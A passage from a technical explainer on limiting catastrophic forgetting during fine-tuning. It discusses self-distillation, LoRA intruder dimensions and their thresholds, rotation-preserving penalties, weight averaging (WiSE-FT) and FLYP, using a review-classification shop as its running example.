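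The model forgot more of the facts it knew less securely. Accuracy on questions that it had answered correctly only under some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%. This would be expected, since a smaller change is enough to alter the model's answer when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

Training only the attention blocks protected old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained other parts of the network separately, held-out accuracy was generally lower when the model had learned more new facts. Attention-only training is therefore useful when the new facts don't matter, but it doesn't remove the conflict between learning and forgetting. It may also be less reliable in larger models. According to an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block did not protect old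 facts, and only training a single matrix within it did. This contradicts the result in the table unless it applies only to those models.

To find out why new facts displace old ones, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers, however many it learned.

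Replacing the real country names with invented ones or random codes removed almost all of the damage, so the damage depended on the real names. This rules out two simpler explanations, that the model had run out of space for facts or that it had learned to answer confidently regardless of what it knew. In either case, random codes should have done as much damage as real names.

Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces with random tokens. Before any training, they measured how similar the base model's activations for each kind were to its activations for real cities, then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

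| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that multiplies a place's activation, its key $k$, by a matrix to get scores for the countries. One small training step on the new fact that place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

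$$\eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\,(k_j \cdot k_h)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the head's vector for country $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Because the keys overlap, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The kernel view of fine-tuning uses the same principle.

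The theory also predicts that forgetting rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The predicted ordering holds for a fixed number of facts, but the measured cosines don't fit the prediction when the number varies. The product is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the random identifiers caused at most 4 points of forgetting and the name-like places caused 10.3. One possible reason is that a component shared by all the activations raises the raw cosines. Mean-centring the activations would test this.

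### How self-distillation reduces both drift and forgetting

Self-distillation reduced forgetting with almost no loss of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as a teacher. They then continued training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

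The second term compares the two models' probabilities at every token of the training examples. It limits how far the outputs move from the teacher's while the first term trains the model on the new facts.

The researchers measured drift for real places that weren't in the training set. They took the middle-layer activation at the last token of each place's name and defined drift as one minus its cosine similarity to the original activation. During the first pass through the training set, drift rose to about 5% in every run. After that, it stayed near 5% with random identifiers and with self-distillation, but rose to about 11% in ordinary SFT on name-like places. By the conversion used earlier, drifts of 5% and 11% correspond to moves of roughly 32% and 47% of an activation's length.

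The model forgot hardly anything in the first 5%, even though it moved substantially from the base model. The increase in distance after it had learned the format predicted forgetting better than the total distance did. Without the random identifiers for comparison, it would have been easy to mistake the early drift for damage.

Keeping the weights close to those of an earlier copy didn't work as well as self-distillation. A penalty on this distance, matched to self-distillation in strength, left forgetting at about 10 points, and a stronger penalty also prevented the model from learning the new facts. LoRA also led to much more forgetting than self-distillation. Which outputs the model had to preserve also mattered. Comparing only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, while comparing 76 random tokens left it at about 10.

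The benefit was harder to measure on ordinary instruction data. The base model's accuracy on known facts was 82.0%. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy was 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had only 229 facts, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and standard SFT may not have lowered accuracy at all.

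### What to measure, and on which texts

The most informative way to measure forgetting is to check how the model's answers change on inputs that resemble the tasks it must still perform. If the shop also wants its model to answer questions about cookware, it can write 100 such questions and compare the base and fine-tuned models' answers. Accuracy shows only which answers have already changed, while the gap in score between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one also shows which are close to changing. Questions that the base model gets right by a small margin are worth including because the fine-tuned model is likely to get those wrong first.

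Without a labelled test, KL divergence on text from outside the training task is the next best choice. The shop can run both models on the same recipes, news and general questions, compute the divergence at each token with the base model as the first argument, and average over tokens so that long texts don't dominate. A low value shows that the model's predictions on that kind of text have hardly changed. A high value is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, for example, the outputs changed long before the representations decayed.

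Divergence on the kitchen reviews is harder to interpret, even though *RL's Razor* found the strongest relationship between divergence and forgetting when it measured divergence on the new task. That task had many correct answers, so the divergence reflected which of them the model had chosen, whereas each of the shop's reviews has only one correct label. When fine-tuning raises that label's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the divergence with the base model first is 0.31, as calculated earlier. At 0.99 it is 1.17, although only the model's confidence has changed. The shop can use this measure to compare runs on the same reviews at similar accuracy and confidence, but not to decide whether a particular run is safe.

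Activation drift is most useful for finding where a known problem begins. The inputs should come from the ability at risk, as the real place names did for Kaplan and colleagues. The model tuned only on the answer format is again a useful reference. The shop can also measure how much of the drift points in a harmful direction. If $g$ is the gradient of an old answer's lead with respect to the base model's activation, then

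$$\text{predicted change in the lead} \approx g \cdot \delta$$

A large negative value means the drift pushes the model away from the old answer. The approximation is exact only for very small drifts, and it ignores changes in the layers above. To get the exact effect of the drift at that layer, the shop can patch the fine-tuned activation into the base model and compare the result with the change in the fine-tuned model's answer. If the base model still answers correctly with the patched activation but the fine-tuned model doesn't, the cause is in the layers above or in other tokens.

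## Choosing a training method that limits harmful change

If a model's frozen activations already separate the labels well enough, the model doesn't need to change. Otherwise, the choices are which weights to train, how fast and for how long to train them, whether to penalise change, and whether to average the fine-tuned weights with the base model's.

### Whether a linear probe is enough

A linear probe leaves the base model unchanged, so the model keeps its earlier abilities, but it forgoes any accuracy that fine-tuning would have added. Goyal and colleagues compared the two methods on seven image datasets with CLIP. On the four where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was between 64% and 88%, fine-tuning was at most 2.4 points more accurate than the probe, and on photographs of flowers it was 5.5 points less accurate. On the other three (wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, satellite images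 and images of tumour tissue), CLIP's zero-shot predictions were poor, and fine-tuning was 3.6 to 20.3 points more accurate.

The results split the same way on shifted data. The probe was 2.4 points ahead on shifted versions of ImageNet, but fine-tuning was ahead by 3.9 points on images from new cameras and by 8.7 on satellite images from other times and places. Good zero-shot accuracy is therefore a reason to try a probe first.

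Having few labels is a weaker reason to choose a probe over fine-tuning. With only four labelled images per class, fine-tuning scored 63.1% on tumour tissue and the probe scored 60.4%. With 32 per class, the scores were 75.2% and 67.0%.

The shop can train probes on 125, 250 and 500 reviews and compare their accuracy on held-out ones. If accuracy is still rising at 500, more labels would help. If it has levelled off below what the shop needs, the frozen activations are probably limiting it, and the shop should try another layer or fine-tune. The shop shouldn't rely on accuracy on the training reviews, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labels when there are so few reviews.

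### How LoRA and full fine-tuning change a weight matrix

If the probe doesn't perform well enough, the usual choice is between LoRA and updating all the weights. LoRA has a clear advantage for keeping old abilities because removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. The shop could switch the adapter on for reviews and off for everything else, but the model can still lose old abilities while the adapter is on.

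Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the two methods through the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $v_i$. The parts with the largest singular values affect the output most.

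Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest parts of the weight matrix, while LoRA often added new strong parts, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. To find them, they decompose the matrix before and after training and compare each of the ten strongest output directions after training with every output direction from before. A direction is an intruder if its cosine with every earlier direction is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

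An intruder can lie within the space that the old directions cover. In a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix, these directions usually span the whole space, so any new direction is a mixture of them. A direction that mixes all 1,152 equally has a cosine of only 0.03 with each one.

LoRA produced intruders in both RoBERTa and Llama 2 7B, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256. Larger training sets produced more intruders until the number levelled off, so a few hundred examples should create fewer than the large sets used in most of these experiments.

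### Whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting

On single tasks, LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But its forgetting depended heavily on the settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with LoRA at several learning rates and measured forgetting as the loss on a sample of the model's pretraining text. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant relationship with accuracy on the task. In Llama 2 7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

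A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To test this, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each trained matrix by multiplying its singular value by a number below 1. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, reducing that value to 30% of its original size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa trained to recognise duplicate questions, reducing it to 70% also removed a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy.

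As a control, they weakened a neighbouring pretrained direction with a similar singular value, and forgetting increased. This control is less informative than it looks, because weakening an intruder mostly undoes part of the fine-tuning, while weakening a pretrained direction damages the base model. A better control would undo an equally large part of the fine-tuning that doesn't involve an intruder.

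The number of intruder dimensions can also be misleading. *VeFA* (2025) reports that, in a larger version of RoBERTa, some layers had a moderate number of intruders whose combined strength was very high, while other layers had the reverse. It is therefore worth recording the intruders' singular values as well as their number.

The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA reduces forgetting when one model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the adapter into the weights after each one and starting a new adapter. Intruders accumulated, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% for BERT with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final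 accuracy was also lower (59.5% against 64.5%), so it seems to have forgotten less partly because it learned less. If the shop later adds a delivery-complaints task, it can avoid the problem by training a separate adapter and not merging the two.

### A threshold for each weight matrix

A 2026 formula estimates how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, treat the adapter's strongest part as a single new direction, positioned at random relative to the old ones. For a square matrix with $p$ singular values, the critical strength is

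$$\bar\theta = \left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z_0}{z_0^2 - \sigma_i^2}\right]^{-1}$$

where $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. (Other shapes need an extra term.) The sum is larger when many singular values are close to the top, so a weaker update is then enough to create an intruder. Suppose the largest singular value of a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix is 1 and $z_0$ is 1.01. If all the other values are 0, the critical strength is 0.97. If half of them are 0.8 and half are 0, it is 0.54.

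LoRA multiplies $BA$ by a scaling factor $\gamma$, which is a setting called alpha divided by the rank. If the whole adapter is then multiplied by a number $s$, an intruder should appear at

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

where $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of $BA$. If the adapter's strongest part has a strength of 0.6 and the critical strength is 0.54, then $s^*$ is 0.9. The adapter as trained has $s = 1$, so it has already crossed the threshold.

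Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, including some that aren't ordinary transformers. They varied $s$ for 9,840 weight matrices and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of matrices overall, and this share ranged from about 70% in OLMo 2 to 99% in a mixture-of-experts model. Intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

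The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices gave 83%, though this requires measuring the thresholds first. The choice of $z_0$ can also change the prediction by more than a factor of two. Stronger evidence is that, given one matrix that had intruders at $s = 1$ and one that didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time.

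The thresholds were also related to forgetting. For 16 adapters, Xie and Alanwar increased the strength $s$ until perplexity on Wikipedia text reached 1.5 times its original value. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) This strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median threshold. In Mistral 7B, strengthening only the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while the same total change in the other matrices raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the difference was only about 1.5 times.

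Mistral 7B with rank 256 was the most fragile case, with intruders in 91% of its matrices under the usual settings. Xie and Alanwar retrained it with a cap on $\gamma$ for each matrix, meant to keep the adapter's strongest part at 70% of the critical strength. They also tried halving the learning rate:

| Mistral 7B, rank 256 | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text | Choosing sensible endings (HellaSwag) | School maths |
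|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 62.6% | – |
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Capped scaling | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The cap reduced forgetting by 62%, but halving the learning rate reduced it by 76%. Lowering $\gamma$ equally for all matrices worked about as well as setting it separately for each. The cap also needs an earlier training run to estimate how strong the adapter will become. The formula is therefore most useful as a check on whether a gentler run is worth trying. In Qwen2.5 7B, which was far below its thresholds, the cap changed almost nothing. Halving the learning rate reduced the already small rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14.

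### Why low rank doesn't guarantee a small change

Rank limits only the number of directions in an update, and concentrating the same amount of change in fewer directions makes each one stronger. The overall size of a matrix, its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. An update of size 10 has a singular value of 10 if it has a single direction, but singular values of 0.5 if it is spread evenly over 400 directions. An input along the single strong direction changes 20 times as much as any input can under the spread-out update.

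Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, and that the strongest direction was typically below 1% of the critical strength. LoRA concentrated a comparable amount of change in far fewer directions.

Raising the rank doesn't reliably remove intruders. In Mistral, the share of matrices with intruders rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders disappeared in a Llama 2 model at rank 2,048, where LoRA begins to behave like full fine-tuning. They also recommend setting alpha to twice the rank, because a fixed alpha of 8 led to more intruders and more forgetting at the same task accuracy. Xie and Alanwar's Mistral adapter used this setting and still crossed its thresholds.

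Another option is to apply LoRA to only some layers, and Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason to include the middle ones. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that training only the attention blocks makes sense if the model has no new facts to learn.

### Learning rate and number of passes

Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training set is a poor basis for choosing a learning rate. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for ten passes at two learning rates, one ten times the other, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Accuracy on ImageNet differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy on images from shifted distributions differed by as much as 8. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on shifted images by 8.

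The learning rate matters even more with LoRA, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes as more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning. The shop should try several rates, keep those within about a percentage point of the best accuracy on kitchen reviews, and choose the one with the highest accuracy on book reviews. If it has no labelled book reviews, the lowest of these rates is the safer choice.

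A training run should also save a checkpoint after each pass, because performance on other data can peak before performance on the training task, as Onda and colleagues found. If a model trained on kitchen reviews gets worse on book reviews while still improving on kitchen reviews, the earlier checkpoint is better for data that differs from the training set. Repeating a small set is riskier when the labels are long written answers. Sheikh's model became fragile after seeing the same solutions eight times.

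### Rotation-preserving fine-tuning and other penalties

A penalty on change can limit the outputs, as self-distillation does, or the weights, as the pull towards pretrained values does. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises only part of the change in the weights. Before training, it decomposes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and stores its $k$ strongest output directions in $U_k$ and input directions in $V_k$. The training loss becomes

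$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{matrices}} \lVert U_k^\top (W - W_0) V_k \rVert_F^2$$

Suppose $W_0$ is a 3 by 3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $k = 2$. The penalty applies to changes in the four entries at the top left, which discourages rescaling the two strongest directions or rotating them into each other. It does not apply to the other five entries, so training can still rotate the strong directions towards the weakest one.

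The argument for protecting this block is that the model's loss should be most sensitive to changes there. In the first attention layer of three models, the block for $k = 768$ made up about 5% of the matrix and accounted for about 20% of the squared size of the gradients. The block is therefore more sensitive than average, but most of the sensitivity lies outside it.

The researchers trained all the weights of three models on about 25,000 maths solutions, for 12 or 20 passes. They then averaged scores over six maths tests and over six other tests, covering science, general knowledge, instruction-following, safety and truthfulness:

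| Model | Maths: base | Maths: SFT | Maths: with penalty | Other tests: base | Other tests: SFT | Other tests: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty helped in every case, but its advantage on the other tests was only 0.1 to 1.6 points, and the results have no error bars. In the smallest model, where forgetting was worst, the penalty prevented about a quarter of it. Training with the penalty took 6% more computing time and about 60% more peak memory than ordinary SFT.

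The penalty also reduced drift. The average activation for each test generally stayed closer to the base model's than it did after ordinary SFT. This measure can't detect changes that cancel out across inputs.

Protecting the whole matrix instead of the strongest block kept more of the old abilities in Qwen2.5 7B. In a separate evaluation with one answer per question, the model averaged 55.2 on the other tests, compared with 55.3 for the base model, 53.2 with the partial penalty and 51.1 after SFT. But it learned less maths, and Llama learned almost none. All the runs compared used the same $\lambda$, so a weaker penalty on the whole matrix might have been a better compromise.

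In that evaluation of Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA did worse than ordinary SFT on both maths and the other tests. With rank 32, the maths average fell to 35.2, below the base model's, and the average on the other tests fell to 48.6. The comparison included only one rank, so better settings might have helped, but low rank gave no protection here. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B. The penalty uses data representing the model's old abilities, and forgetting fell further when these data came from more sources.

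A penalty can also act directly on the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) penalised the squared distance between each image's final activation before and after training. CKA similarity to the zero-shot model was 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.00 with the penalty. Even with the penalty, only 67% of the latents active in the zero-shot model remained active, though some of that change may come from latents close to the autoencoder's cutoff.

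### Averaging the weights afterwards

Instead of limiting change during training, the shop can undo part of it afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT. It takes a weighted average of every weight in the zero-shot and fine-tuned models:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + t\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With $t = 0$ the result is the zero-shot model, and with $t = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. The 2021 results for a large CLIP model were better than either:

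| CLIP trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the weights, $t = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

On six other shifted datasets, averaging scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than fine-tuning, and at most 0.3 points lower on data from the training source.

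Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a useless one. It works here because both models share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues also studied the simpler case of training only the head, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. The zero-shot model had larger gaps between its top two scores on shifted images, and the trained model had larger gaps on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged model therefore tended to give the more reliable model's answer.

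Averaging is closely related to self-distillation. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, analyse a linear image model with pretrained weights $W_0$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the training images cover, and let $W_\star$ be the smallest matrix that solves the new task. Fine-tuning ends at $W_0(I - P) + W_\star$, so it changes only the covered directions, as in Kumar and colleagues' theory. Self-distillation from the base model, with strength $\lambda$, ends at

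$$W_0\left(I - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}P\right) + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}W_\star$$

Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights with $t = 1/(1+\lambda)$ gives exactly the same matrix. In this model, the only difference is that the shop can choose $t$ after training but has to train again for each new $\lambda$. The match won't be as exact in deep networks.

Averaging is even simpler with LoRA. It replaces each matrix $W_0 + \gamma BA$ with $W_0 + t\gamma BA$, so the shop only has to multiply its adapter by $t$. Here $t$ is the same multiplier as $s$ in the threshold formula, so averaging can also bring an adapter back below its thresholds. In one Llama 3.1 8B adapter trained on maths, Xie and Alanwar measured a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 7.2 at full strength and 6.3 at half strength.

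Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the shop shouldn't assume that $t = 0.5$ is best for a language model. It can try values of $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on labelled kitchen and book reviews. If accuracy on kitchen reviews drops sharply at intermediate values, averaging the two models' weights won't help. Averaging also needs a base model that can already do the task zero-shot, because a new, randomly initialised head has no useful pretrained version to average with.

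### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found that CLIP did better if fine-tuning used the same loss as pretraining. Their method, FLYP (finetune like you pretrain), turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a tulip". For image $i$ in a batch, with image vector $f_i$ and caption vector $g_i$, both scaled to length 1, it minimises

$$-\ln \frac{e^{f_i \cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_i \cdot g_j}}$$

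plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. Training updates both the image and the text part of the model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates the image part and a classification head.

With a smaller CLIP model than the one in the table above, FLYP scored 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.2% on shifted images, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Probing before fine-tuning roughly matched FLYP on shifted images (60.5%) but scored lower on ImageNet (81.8%). FLYP also did better with few labels. On film reviews shown as images of text, it scored 68.0% with 32 examples per class, compared with 63.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

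No single part of the method explains the gain. Accuracy fell when Goyal and colleagues kept the captions but used an ordinary classification loss, and when they froze the text part of the model. Correcting an apparent flaw in the method's loss also lowered accuracy, by 1.3 points on tumour tissue. If a batch contains two images of tulips, the loss pushes each image away from the other's identical caption, and the correction removed such terms.

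The shop's model already comes close to this, because it answers through its original output layer and trains with the next-token loss from pretraining.

A comparison from 2026 shows that neither FLYP nor weight averaging is always better. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives these results for the smaller CLIP model:

| Method | ImageNet | Three shifted datasets | Two sets of difficult images |
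|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 62.6% | 52.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 66.6% | 50.0% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 64.7% | 50.9% |

The two methods can also be combined. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, averaging FLYP's weights with those of the zero-shot model raised accuracy on shifted images from 60.2% to 63.2%, compared with 61.3% for WiSE-FT.

Newer methods improve on both with more elaborate penalties. TRACER adds self-distillation from a teacher whose weights are an average over the whole training run, whereas many earlier methods use a teacher that follows the current model, so its influence fades as training converges. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that TRACER gives consistent gains on shifted images with three CLIP models. Morelli and colleagues penalise the activation of latents that were inactive in the zero-shot model, and match or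 exceed the best earlier results on ImageNet and its shifted versions. But they note that the plain penalty on activation distance recovers most of the robustness. A team working with image-text models can therefore start with averaging, which needs no extra training, and treat the newer methods as refinements.

In Morelli and colleagues' measurements, WiSE-FT had a CKA of 0.83 with the zero-shot model, well below the activation penalty's 1.00, so low drift does not explain why averaging works. The shop should choose $t$ by accuracy on shifted data rather than by similarity to the base model.

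### Choosing by situation

The shop has few labels and expects shifted data, so the first two rows below apply to it. The evidence for each row comes mostly from one kind of model, so each also needs its own measurement.

| Situation | Start with | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few labels | A linear probe if zero-shot accuracy is good; otherwise fine-tuning through the original output layer | Held-out accuracy with a quarter, half and all of the labels | Goyal and colleagues: the probe was close or better where zero-shot accuracy was good, and up to 20 points behind where it was poor (images) |
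| Expected shift | Fine-tuning at a low learning rate, then averaging with the base weights | Accuracy on a small labelled set from another source, at several values of $t$ | Wortsman and colleagues: 8.3 points better than fine-tuning on shifted data (images) |
| New facts to learn | Training the feed-forward blocks or all weights, with self-distillation | Accuracy on the new facts and on similar facts the base model knew | Kaplan and colleagues: 93% of new facts learned and 91% accuracy on old ones, against 78% without self-distillation (one small language model) |
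| Old abilities to keep | A separate LoRA adapter that can be switched off; if it must stay on, a lower learning rate or a weaker adapter | Tests of the old abilities, KL divergence on unrelated text, and the number and strength of intruders | Xie and Alanwar: halving the learning rate cut forgetting by 76% in Mistral, with little to gain in Qwen |
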